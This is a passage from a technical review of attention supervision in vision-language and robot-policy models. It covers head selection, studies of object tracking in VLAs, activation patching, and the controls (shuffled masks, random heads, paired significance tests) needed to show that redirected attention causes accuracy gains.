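In a test on about 240 images, supervising five selected heads gave 13 fewer correct answers than supervising the attention averaged over every layer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues supervised ten heads and scored 3.0 points higher than EASE, the method from *Attend to Evidence*. EASE supervises the averaged attention of one layer during reinforcement learning.

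The comparison with EASE is weaker evidence for selecting heads than it looks, because the two methods started from different models. Wang and colleagues ran EASE themselves on the original Qwen3.5-4B, where it scored 73.6%, the same as that type of reinforcement learning without the attention loss. Their own method started from a fine-tuned model that already scored 76.1%. With the attention loss turned off during reinforcement learning, their model scored 75.7%, 2.1 points above EASE. Most of the advantage was therefore present without an attention loss during reinforcement learning, the phase in which EASE applies its own. A proper comparison would start both methods from the same model.

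The two studies don't contradict each other about single layers, either. EASE supervises one layer's average, and Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also found that supervising only the last layer worked less well than supervising all layers. They still disagree about whether a few heads are enough. Deng and colleagues add to this disagreement because they got better results from selected heads than from all heads.

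The five heads may have done badly mainly because of how they were selected. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki ranked heads by their attention to the image and by their attention to the target patches, then kept five that ranked high on both. They didn't test whether the model used these heads. The untrained model gave crossings less attention than average at the supervised position, so there may have been no good heads to find by ranking attention. Patching could have identified heads that affect the count regardless of where they attend, but nobody has tried this on the task.

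Five heads are also only 0.6% of the model's 784, while ten heads are 8% of the 128 that Wang and colleagues could choose from. If several heads carry the same information, as patching studies suggest, training five of them may barely change the answer. A test with 5, 20, 60 and 784 heads would separate the effect of the number of heads from the effect of how well they were selected.

The effect probably also depends on the task. When a model only has to count crossings, supervision can direct all its heads at crossings without hurting its score, because the test requires no other abilities. The questions that Wang and colleagues used require the model to read several objects in turn and reason about them, so redirecting every head is more likely to hurt performance.

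Finally, the losses differ in how much freedom they leave the heads. The KL loss leaves them some when it applies to their average attention over a layer, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.3% when it applied to every head separately. The contrast loss that Wang and colleagues used also applies to each head separately, but it only trains the head to attend more to the object than to a small piece of background. A strict loss on all heads and a lenient loss on a few heads may therefore disturb the model less than those descriptions suggest, and neither result shows what swapping the two losses would do.

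To settle whether the choice of heads matters, a study would need to train the same model on the same task with the same loss, using separate runs to supervise heads chosen by patching, heads chosen by attention ranking, random heads from the same layers, and all heads. None of the studies in the table below has done this. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points relative to the matched baseline.

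| Study and model | Head selection | Matched baseline | Change in attention | Change in accuracy | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All heads in six layers, chosen by analysing heads | Same fine-tuning without the loss | Not measured | +2.6 (SynReal), +1.7 (PixMo-Count) | Discovered heads only; wrong regions |
| Sandhu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B (no attention loss) | Drop in image attention, then ablation | Same training on layer-matched random heads | Not reported | Captions with a hallucinated object: 10% compared with 40% | Captions of equal length; more random sets |
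| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning | Attention, confirmed by ablation | Same two phases without the loss | Preference about 0.75 before and 0.76 after, on different responses | +1.8 (0.5 to 2.9) | Random heads; random regions; repeated training |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, reinforcement learning | Same ten heads | Same reinforcement learning without the loss | Preference 0.86 compared with 0.76 | +0.9 (−0.5 to 2.2) | Random heads; random regions; repeated training |
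| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Top five heads by attention on each example | Same two phases without the loss | Attention share 0.54 compared with 0.21 | +2.5 (0.3 to 4.7) | Random heads; random regions; repeated training |
| EASE, rerun by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | One layer's average | Same type of reinforcement learning without the loss | Not reported | 0.0 | Same starting model as Localization-Head Alignment |
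| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All heads, averaged by layer | Same fine-tuning without the loss | Crossings rise from below to above average | +7.6 to +16.3 (narrow tasks), +0.6 to +0.8 (RefCOCO) | Random heads; wrong regions; same labels given as text |

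## Effects of attention supervision on robot policies

A robot arm's movements are easier to interpret than a VLM's answers. When a VLM answers "red", we can't tell from the word alone whether the model read the colour or guessed it. With a robot, we can swap the positions of the butter and the milk, ask for the butter, and record whether the arm goes to the butter or to where the butter stood during training. In a simulator, we can also move one object and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do in a photograph.

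Robots are a good way to test whether attention supervision changes behaviour. One vision-language-action (VLA) model trained with an attention loss succeeds more often in simulation and on real robots. In another VLA, when an object is moved, the model's attention follows it, but the arm mostly goes to the object's old position.

### From an instruction to a movement

Much of this research uses π0 and π0.5, two VLAs from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Each combines a VLM with a smaller transformer called the action expert. The VLM processes the camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the banana". The action expert has its own tokens, which start as random noise and attend to the image and instruction tokens. Over several steps, it turns the noise into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

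Unlike in LLaVA-1.5, image and instruction tokens in π0 and π0.5 attend to each other, so the image tokens can hold information about which object the instruction names. The instruction can therefore affect the movement either directly, when action tokens attend to the instruction tokens, or indirectly, when they attend to image tokens that carry information from the instruction.

### Object heads in GuidedVLA

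Jia and colleagues built GuidedVLA by adding three groups of specialised heads to π0's action expert. They decided in advance what each group should do, instead of using patching to find the heads. The mass loss trains the object heads to direct the action tokens' attention to the object the robot should grasp or to its destination. The skill heads learn to recognise the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing. The depth heads can attend only to features from a separate model that estimates depth.

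The researchers tested each group alone and all three together on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus takes the tabletop tasks from an older benchmark, LIBERO, and varies seven factors, including camera angle, lighting and object layout. In RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed robot performs tasks in randomised scenes. The table gives success rates.

| Test | π0 | Object heads | Skill heads | Depth heads | All three |
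|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, overall | 68.2% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | 69.6% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions | 63.1% | 63.5% | 61.7% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, eight tasks | 77.4% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 90.6% |

The object heads alone improve the LIBERO-Plus score by 5.2 points, compared with 7.2 for all three groups together. The skill heads alone improve it by 4.3 points and the depth heads alone by 3.5, even though neither group has a loss that supervises where in the image it attends. Much of the benefit may therefore come from something the three versions share, such as the extra attention branch. Jia and colleagues report that versions without separate roles for the heads did worse under matched settings, so extra capacity is probably not the whole explanation.

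The real-robot tests covered six tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing a beaker in a heating mantle, with 20 trials per task in each condition. The full model raised average success from 56% to 76% when object positions varied within the range seen in training, from 44% to 68% with distracting objects on the table, and from 58% to 79% under different lighting.

The object heads alone improved success much less than the full model did. Jia and colleagues tested them on two of the six tasks. Across the three conditions, π0 succeeded in 66 of 120 trials, the version with only object heads in 73, and the full model in 88. The seven-trial difference between π0 and the version with only object heads could easily be chance.

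Training raised the share of attention on the object from 8% in π0 to 84% in GuidedVLA, by one strict measure. A further experiment tested whether this shift affects performance, using versions whose object heads had to put a set fraction of their attention on the object. As the fraction rose from 0.25 to 1, success on changed layouts rose from 61.3% to 74.6% (or 77.4%, according to a figure caption).

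This experiment comes close to varying attention alone, but the low end of the range is a misleading baseline. Without supervision, π0 puts about 0.27 of its attention on the object by the same measure and succeeds on 69.6% of changed layouts. The version held at 0.25 does eight points worse, perhaps because the loss forces its added heads to attend to irrelevant things. The benefit over π0 is therefore five to eight points, about half the difference across the full range.

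### Attention that follows the object while the arm does not

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether six VLAs follow an object that has moved. They used five LIBERO tasks in which the requested object is always in the same place in the demonstrations. For each episode, they recorded where the gripper first closed.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's original position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. π0.5 did better, but it still went to the original position in 121 of 200 episodes and to the object in 42.

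An arm that returns to an object's training location could be following the familiar scene or the familiar instruction. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, which was not at its own training location. Three models (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) mostly carried out the scene's original task. The other three (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) mostly went to where the requested object had been in training. π0.5 did this in 157 of 200 episodes and closed on the object itself in only two.

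π0.5's attention follows the named object when it is moved. Zhang and colleagues measured attention from the words that name an object to the patches of the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Over nine moved objects, the patches showing the object received on average 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch. When the instruction named something else, they received only 1.3 times as much. In π0, the figure for the named object was 0.8, so its attention didn't follow the moved object.

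### Blocking the two routes

Zhang and colleagues then blocked each route from the instruction to the action tokens in π0.5, again with swapped objects. They removed what they call the grounding pathway by preventing image tokens from attending to the instruction, and the direct pathway by preventing action tokens from attending to it. Each row of the table covers 200 episodes.

| Blocked pathway | First close on the moved object | First close at the old place | Completed tasks |
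|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column leaves out two tasks in which the moved object happened to be where another object had been during training, because a memorised movement could also have reached it there. The last column includes these tasks, so completed tasks can outnumber first closes on the object.

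π0.5 therefore uses the object's current position, but the direct pathway often overrides it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the gripper still closed on the object in 199 of 200 episodes. Both pathways lead to the same place until someone moves the object. In π0, blocking the direct pathway didn't help, and the arm went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes.

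A further experiment tested what information the direct pathway carries. In a scene where the task was to pick up the orange juice, the researchers gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object while the image tokens still received the original one. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper closed where the second object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens received the original instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct pathway can retrieve a memorised location.

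### Pathway-Separated Guidance

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Pathway-Separated Guidance, needs no training and doesn't steer attention toward a chosen region. It changes how much each pathway contributes to the movement. At every step, the action expert predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which to change its current draft of the movement. The method also computes $v_{-g}$, the prediction with the main camera's image tokens blocked from reading object names, and $v_{-d}$, the prediction with the action tokens blocked from reading the instruction. It then uses

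$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,(v - v_{-g}) - (v - v_{-d})$$

The first difference estimates the effect of the grounding pathway, which the method amplifies, and the second estimates the effect of the direct pathway, which it removes. In an invented example, positive values point toward the moved butter and negative values toward its old place. If $v$ is −2, $v_{-g}$ is −3 and $v_{-d}$ is 1, the result is −2 + 5 × 1 + 3 = 6, so the movement is now toward the butter instead of its old place.

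With attention supervision, π0.5 first closed on the right object in 52.6% of episodes across ten tasks with swapped objects, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers had tuned the method partly on these tasks, but success also rose in episodes they had kept separate, from 13.9% to 28.2%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

The method works only when the model can already find the object. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name didn't draw the model's attention to the right image patches. When the method was applied to π0, the gripper's first close was on the object in six of 500 episodes, and the robot completed no tasks.

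The arm can reach the object and still fail the task. When the researchers moved targets more than 30 cm and replaced the grounding term with a push in the true direction, the arm reached 81% of the targets but completed only 18% of the tasks.

### Attention overlap and hidden objects

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) compared where action tokens attend with what happens when the object disappears from the image. It tested π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older VLA that generates movements token by token, as a language model generates words. The overlap between the 10% of patches with the most attention and the patches showing the target objects was 0.14 for π0.5 and 0.15 for OpenVLA, measured as the number of patches in both groups divided by the number in either.

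Painting background over the target object had a much larger effect than one might expect from these figures. It reduced the success rate by an average of 76 percentage points in π0.5 and 48 in OpenVLA, even though the two models have almost the same overlap. OpenVLA's normal success rate was lower, averaging 70.5% over LIBERO's four sets of tasks compared with 96.9% for π0.5, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the drops.

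The overlap is low partly because the measure limits the overlap possible for small objects. In an image with 256 patches, the top 10% is about 26 patches. An object that covers five patches can have an overlap of at most 5/26, or 0.19, even if all five are among the most attended. An overlap of 0.14 may therefore be close to the maximum for a small object. Shi and colleagues call the measure conservative.

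Hiding an object also tests something different from moving it, because a policy that fails when the object is hidden can still go to the wrong place when the object moves. π0.5 needs to see the object to complete the task, but it may use the image mainly to adjust its grasp once the arm has arrived. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the action tokens attended less to the requested object the farther the gripper was from it, which fits this explanation.

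### What activation patching finds in VLAs

Patching can test more directly where the action expert gets its information. Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, patched π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. They used pairs of inputs in which the requested objects were in different places, and measured how far a patch moved the arm's predicted path $\tau$ toward the path for the other object:

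$$E = \frac{(\tau_{\text{patched}} - \tau_{\text{original}}) \cdot (\tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{original}})}{\lVert \tau_{\text{other}} - \tau_{\text{original}} \rVert^2}$$

If the other path runs 20 cm to the right of the original and the patch shifts the arm 10 cm to the right, $E$ is 0.5. Shifts up or down don't affect $E$.

The action expert can read from every layer of the VLM, but a few layers had most of the effect. In MolmoBot, patching only what the expert receives from layer 24 gave an $E$ of over 0.5, and patching three neighbouring layers gave close to 0.7. In π0.5, patching the best three layers gave over 0.7.

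Swann and colleagues then tested this finding by training modified versions of MolmoBot. A version that kept only three of the 36 connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. They also fine-tuned versions with a single connection, and the one that kept layer 24 succeeded in 44.5% of episodes, compared with 17.8% for the one that kept layer 12. They tested only one control layer, but studies of attention supervision need this kind of comparison, in which researchers train the same model at a place chosen by patching and at another place.

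They also found that patching the object's name in the early to middle layers changed which object the arm went to. The object's location was in later text tokens and, in π0.5, also in the image tokens. Blocking π0.5's direct pathway may therefore remove some correct location information along with the memorised place, and the count of first closes measures only the net effect of these two changes.

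In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied how the action experts of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 use language. They kept the images fixed and corrupted the instruction in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. They patched the output of each attention layer and scored the predicted movements against recorded demonstrations.

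Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" changed to "right", but weakly when the instruction named an object that appears in no LIBERO scene. The weak reaction is compatible with the finding that an object's name sends π0.5's arm to a memorised place, because an object the model never saw in training has no such place. The familiar scene may then determine the movement. The scores are not enough to tell, because they measure whether language affects the predicted movement, not where the arm would go.

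Most of these results come from attribution patching, a fast approximation that uses gradients. Wulff and Cangelosi compared it with exact patching and found a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the approximation predicted a large effect of the opposite sign. Exact patching is therefore the better way to choose components of π0.5 for supervision. These experiments ranked layers, so they don't show which heads to supervise.

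Other studies patch different activations. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced activations at every step of a robot's episode with those from another episode. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, injecting visual activations recovered almost the same behaviour even without an instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes patching four VLAs' representations of the instruction, and scores each patch by how much of the difference in movement it recovers. In three of the models, including π0.5, the patches replace keys and values computed from the instruction. In the fourth, VLA-Adapter, they replace seven tokens that depend on the instruction, or the attention output at those tokens.

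### Why attention changes the movement in some cases

The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measure attention from different tokens. In π0.5, the tokens for the object's name attend to the moved object, but blocking only the action tokens' attention to the name barely changed how many times the gripper first closed on the object (30 compared with 29). Blocking the image tokens' attention to the name reduced that count to zero. The arm seems to find the object through image tokens that have attended to its name, and a map of the name's own attention doesn't measure that step. Supervising the name's attention in π0.5 would improve a map that already looks good and might not change what the arm does.

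Jia and colleagues supervised attention at a more useful point, in the action expert, where whatever the object heads copy from the image can affect the movement directly. Even there, attention doesn't determine where the arm goes. When Zhang and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct pathway, the gripper first closed on the moved object more than twice as often, while the action tokens' attention to the object at the start of the episode rose by only about 4%. An attention loss could strengthen the visual information and still leave a memorised movement strong enough to override it.

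Whether the policy memorises positions depends on the training scenes. If the butter is in the same spot in every demonstration, the object heads can minimise the attention loss by attending to that spot whenever the instruction mentions butter, without recognising butter. The attention maps then look right, but the heads may attend to the milk if the butter and milk are swapped.

GuidedVLA's results on changed layouts don't rule this out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary π0 reached the requested target in 90% of LIBERO-Plus episodes with changed layouts, but in none of 500 episodes with swapped objects. A policy can therefore do well on changed layouts without following an object to a new place. The real-robot trials are better evidence because object positions varied in training, but the object heads alone added little in those trials.

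Running GuidedVLA on the scenes with swapped objects would show whether its arm follows the object. A second experiment could train it on fixed and varied object positions, each with and without the attention loss. If the loss helps only when positions vary, adding the loss also requires demonstrations with varied positions. If varied positions alone make the arm follow the object, the attention loss may be unnecessary for this purpose.

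## Testing whether answers depend on the redirected attention

A model can have better attention maps and higher accuracy after training without the maps having caused the gain. Attention can move without affecting the answers, and the extra loss can improve the answers without making them depend more on the object. Both have happened in published work, so we need tests that separate these possibilities.

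### How attention can move without changing the answer

Suppose training moves a fraction $\delta$ of a head's attention from a patch of sky to the kite. The head's output then changes by

$$o' - o = \delta\,(v_{\text{kite}} - v_{\text{sky}})\,W_O$$

Let $c_j$ be how much the logit difference between the right and wrong answers would rise per unit of attention added to token $j$. For small changes, moving $\delta$ of attention from the sky to the kite raises this difference by about $\delta\,(c_{\text{kite}} - c_{\text{sky}})$. With invented values of $\delta$ = 0.5, $c_{\text{kite}}$ = 2.0 and $c_{\text{sky}}$ = 0.2, the rise is 0.9, which multiplies the odds of "red" over "blue" by about 2.5.

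The rise can also be close to zero. $c_{\text{kite}}$ and $c_{\text{sky}}$ are almost equal if the head's value matrix discards colour, or if the encoder has copied the kite's colour into the sky patch next to it. Both are zero if the head's output changes a lot but in a direction that does not affect later layers. Other heads may also offset part of the change. If they offset 70% of it, as in the study of backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, only 0.27 of the 0.9 remains.

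Training usually changes the value and output matrices too. Let $u_j = v_j W_O$ be what the head would write if it attended only to token $j$, and let primes mark the trained model. The full change in the head's output is

$$o' - o = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,u_j \;+\; \sum_j a'_j\,(u'_j - u_j)$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of reading from different places, and the right-hand sum is the effect of copying different information. A gain in accuracy could come entirely from copying different information, or from other parts of the network, even if the attention maps have changed a lot.

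Localization-Head Alignment more than doubled Qwen2.5-VL-3B's attention share but barely affected accuracy before reinforcement learning. A robot experiment gave a similar result. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks in which a visual cue, such as the camera angle, always matched the instruction, then tested them with the cue from one task and the instruction from the other. A loss that reduced attention to the image increased the instruction's relative influence, but π0 and π0.5 still followed the visual cue 68% and 79% of the time, respectively.

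Researchers argued about a closely related question in 2019, using text classifiers with a single attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that choosing new weights separately for every input, with the rest of the network frozen, allows far more freedom than a trained model has. They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, but those models' weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. On some datasets, uniform attention did about as well as learned attention, so the learned weights couldn't have explained much there.

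The exchange shows that attention maps are informative about the answer for some models and tasks but not others, so we have to test this for each model and task.

### Amplifying attention on objects at inference

One test is to increase a model's attention to the objects without training it. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects and marked every visual token with more than 10% of its area on an object. They then doubled the attention weights on those tokens and rescaled all the weights to sum to one. The test images were photographs from FSC-147, a counting benchmark, and drawings with textured backgrounds. The table shows how often each model gave the exact count.

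| Layers with amplified attention | Qwen, drawings | Kimi, drawings | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 32% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| Early | 35% | 29% | 22.4% | 18.4% |
| Middle | 11% | 24% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Late | 33% | 30% | 20.4% | 14.3% |

In another version, they also halved the attention on the background. When they did this in the late layers, Qwen scored 35% on the drawings and 26.0% on the photographs. The photograph accuracies seem to be based on about 50 images. If so, the gain from 22.0% to 26.0% is two more correct answers.

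Sengupta and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that object masks are the critical factor in making this kind of intervention reliable. One of their schedules, which changed attention to the image without masks, scored 37% on the drawings and 24.0% on the photographs with Qwen, about as good as the best results with masks. The main text also includes no run with misplaced masks, which would have tested the claim directly.

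Amplifying attention in Qwen's middle layers caused a large loss partly because that group has 17 layers, while the other two have eight each. But Kimi's middle group also did worst on the drawings, even though all three of its groups have nine layers. Patching studies often find the most important heads in the middle layers, so amplifying attention there probably changes outputs that later layers depend on. Those later layers are frozen and can't adapt to the change, so the experiment is weak evidence about attention supervision.

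### HINT and the random-region control

The best-known case of researchers crediting a gain to the wrong cause began with *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which used UpDn, a question-answering model that predates today's VLMs. In UpDn, an object detector proposes image regions, a single attention layer weights them according to the question, and a few more layers combine the weighted sum with the question to choose an answer.

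HINT uses maps of human attention for about 6% of the training questions. The maps came from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. HINT uses them to supervise how sensitive the right answer's score is to each region's features, rather than to supervise the model's attention. It penalises every pair of regions whose order by sensitivity differs from their order in the human map.

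Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, which rearranges a standard dataset so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss directly to the attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%, which they attributed to the layers after the attention still being able to ignore the image. They also hid one region at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients.

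Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that HINT made the model "right for the right reasons". *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by giving HINT the wrong regions. One version inverted the human maps, so that the least relevant regions got the highest scores. Another used random scores, either fixed or redrawn in every pass through the data. Each result below is an average over five runs.

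| Fine-tuning of UpDn | VQA-CP test | VQA-CP training set | Ordinary test (VQA v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human maps | 48.2% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted maps | 48.0% | 71.2% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 48.1% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| HINT, random maps redrawn each pass | 48.1% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Zero target for every answer, on 1% of the data | 48.9% | 78.0% | 62.6% |

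The wrong regions worked as well as the right ones, and none of the differences between the versions of HINT was statistically significant. A second method, SCR, gave the same result. The last row shows a loss that Shrestha and colleagues invented to test their explanation. It uses no information about regions and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero, yet it did slightly better than HINT.

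Their explanation is that the extra loss acts as regularisation, stopping the model from fitting its training data too closely. In VQA-CP, "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions, and "yes" is more common in the test questions. Weakening the model's bias towards "no" therefore raises its score even if it makes no better use of the image. The breakdown by question type fits this explanation well. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to about 67% with random maps. On questions outside the yes/no and number categories, its accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.5%.

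The human maps did have some effect. HINT with human maps and HINT with wrong maps were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions, compared with 94% to 97% for pairs of versions with wrong maps. On questions outside the yes/no and number categories, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions, 46.4% with irrelevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. Grounding should help most on these questions, though Shrestha and colleagues don't report a significance test for this breakdown. The overall scores were equal because SCR with relevant regions did worse on yes/no questions, so comparing only overall scores can miss a real effect of the masks.

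Even so, most of the answers were not grounded. For 70% of the correct answers from HINT with human maps, the region the answer was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant regions.

### Replies to Shrestha and colleagues

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that supervision on regions can pass the random-region test. The method trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, to be uncertain when given only the irrelevant ones, and to have gradients that match the human maps and are small everywhere else. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact object masks, UpDn's accuracy on questions with shifted answer frequencies rose from 36.8% to 43.8% with the true regions and fell to 33.3% with random ones. Results on two photograph datasets followed the same pattern.

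This is good evidence that the regions mattered, but the method does not supervise attention. Ying and colleagues tried supervising UpDn's attention weights early on but dropped the approach because it seemed ineffective.

They also found that an explanation's match with the human map predicts accuracy mainly when the explanation is faithful. They called an explanation faithful if hiding the regions it marked as important lowered the model's confidence and keeping only those regions preserved it. Among the most faithful explanations, accuracy rose from about 12.5% to about 90% as the match improved, while among unfaithful ones the match had almost no relationship with accuracy. This suggests that attention on the kite should count in a model's favour only after we have shown that the model uses the information its heads take from that region.

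Reich and Schultz (2024) give a different reply in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. They found that the object detector often missed or misidentified the relevant objects. Only 30% of their training questions had features that contained everything needed for the answer. If the detector labels a kite as a bird, a loss can't train UpDn to use the kite. Reich and Schultz corrected the missing or wrong objects in the training features and then compared losses, including one that aligns attention weights with the annotated regions. The table gives accuracy on questions with shifted answer frequencies for which the detector had found all the relevant objects.

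| Training of UpDn on GQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original features, no region loss | 55.9% |
| Original features, attention loss | 55.3% |
| Corrected features, no region loss | 62.5% |
| Corrected features, attention loss on any object that overlaps the annotated box | 64.0% |
| Corrected features, attention loss only on objects that also have the right name and attributes | 66.2% |

Attention supervision was slightly harmful at first, but gave a gain of 3.6 points once the features represented the objects. More accurate targets produced a larger gain, which suggests that the loss does more than regularise the model. However, the method gave no consistent benefit on a dataset of photographs with less precise annotations.

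### How far the old result applies to current models

Much of the gain in HINT came from a test on which models score higher if they forget which answers were common in training. Most of the benchmarks in recent studies of attention supervision don't reverse which answers are common, so forgetting them would help much less. Current VLMs also have visual tokens for the whole image, which removes most of the problem that Reich and Schultz found with object detectors. The attention losses in the recent studies also act on many heads in a deep network, where later layers can learn to use the heads' outputs.

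Regularisation is still a plausible explanation for small gains, including the gain from the first phase of Localization-Head Alignment.

A little direct evidence comes from newer models. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo 2 on physics problems. When they added a reward for attending to the non-white parts of the image to the rewards for format and accuracy, Molmo 2's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 9.7% and Gemma's fell from 18.3% to 17.1%. Random masks performed comparably, but this is weak evidence because the true masks had such small effects and covered the whole diagram rather than a particular object. The result shows that the problem can still arise, but not how common it is.

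*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) is a looser parallel. Its method hides patches of the input image during reinforcement learning and encourages the model's output to depend on whether they are visible. Hiding random patches worked better than hiding patches chosen for their content, even though the model trained with random patches generally had slightly more scattered attention.

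Tests with shifted answer distributions don't show whether answers depend on the redirected attention either, because models can pass them without using the relevant objects. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz examined UpDn and the transformer LXMERT on two such tests built from GQA and found that between 64% and 68% of the correct answers were badly grounded. We therefore need controls on the training as well as tests of what the trained model depends on.

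### Controls during training

Most of the recent studies include the basic control, an otherwise identical run without the attention loss. It shows how much the loss adds to ordinary fine-tuning but not why.

To test whether the location matters, we give each photograph the mask from another photograph in the same dataset and leave everything else unchanged, including the loss weight and the questions that receive the loss. The shuffled masks have the same sizes overall and tend to be in the same parts of the image. If photographers usually put the object near the centre, heads trained on shuffled masks can still learn to attend to the centre. Comparing this run with one trained on the true masks therefore isolates the benefit of using each object's actual location. We should report how much the shuffled masks overlap the true ones, because a large overlap makes the two runs too similar to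 compare.

A stricter version moves the mask to a part of the same photograph that doesn't contain the object. This can teach the model to ignore the object, which may be why VisFIS fell below its baseline with random regions. The gap between true and wrong masks would then overstate the benefit of the true ones, so the run without the loss is still needed.

Suppose we test three versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The version trained without the attention loss gets 72.0% right, the version with true masks 75.0%, and the version with shuffled masks 74.6%. Because the questions are the same, we can ignore those on which two versions are both right or both wrong. If $b$ questions are right only with the true masks and $c$ are right only in the comparison version, then

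$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A value above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, counting differences in either direction.

| True masks compared with | Right only with true masks | Right only in the other version | Difference | $z$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 90 | 60 | 3.0 points | 2.45 | 0.6 to 5.4 |
| Shuffled masks | 52 | 48 | 0.4 points | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.4 |

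Training with the attention loss helped, but these results don't show that the masks were the reason. The masks may still have made a difference, because the interval allows a benefit of up to 2.4 points. If the two versions kept disagreeing on 10% of questions, a difference of 0.4 points would need about 24,000 questions to reach a $z$ of 1.96.

The calculation treats each version as a single fixed model, so it leaves out the variation between training runs. If a new random seed typically changes accuracy by a point, even the 3.0-point gain is less certain than it looks. Training each version with several seeds is often a better use of compute than adding questions.

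The next control keeps the true masks but supervises random heads from the same layers. If these heads give the same gain, the loss may be useful, but the choice of heads doesn't matter. Matching the random heads on how much they normally attend to the image also helps, because a head that mostly attends to text may respond differently to the loss. Kadir and Sonntag did this in one of their two control sets.

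This control matters even when patching has selected the heads, because a component that carries information in the original model may not be the best place to change the model's behaviour. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact in language models. They then changed the fact by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer strongly affected whether the edit worked, but the patching results were almost no help in choosing it.

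Hase and colleagues edited single facts in MLP layers, so their result may not apply to training attention heads on thousands of images. In training comparisons by Swann and colleagues and by Sandhu and colleagues, the selected components did much better than the controls, but neither study used an attention loss.

### Hiding, moving and replacing the object

Training controls compare accuracy. To find out whether an answer depends on the kite, we have to change the kite.

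The simplest change is to hide the kite, for example by replacing its visual tokens with an average token. Because hiding any part of an image can disturb the model, we then hide an equal number of tokens elsewhere in the photograph and compare the two effects. The hidden area should extend one token past the kite's edge, since the encoder spreads object information into neighbouring tokens. The comparison area should not overlap that margin.

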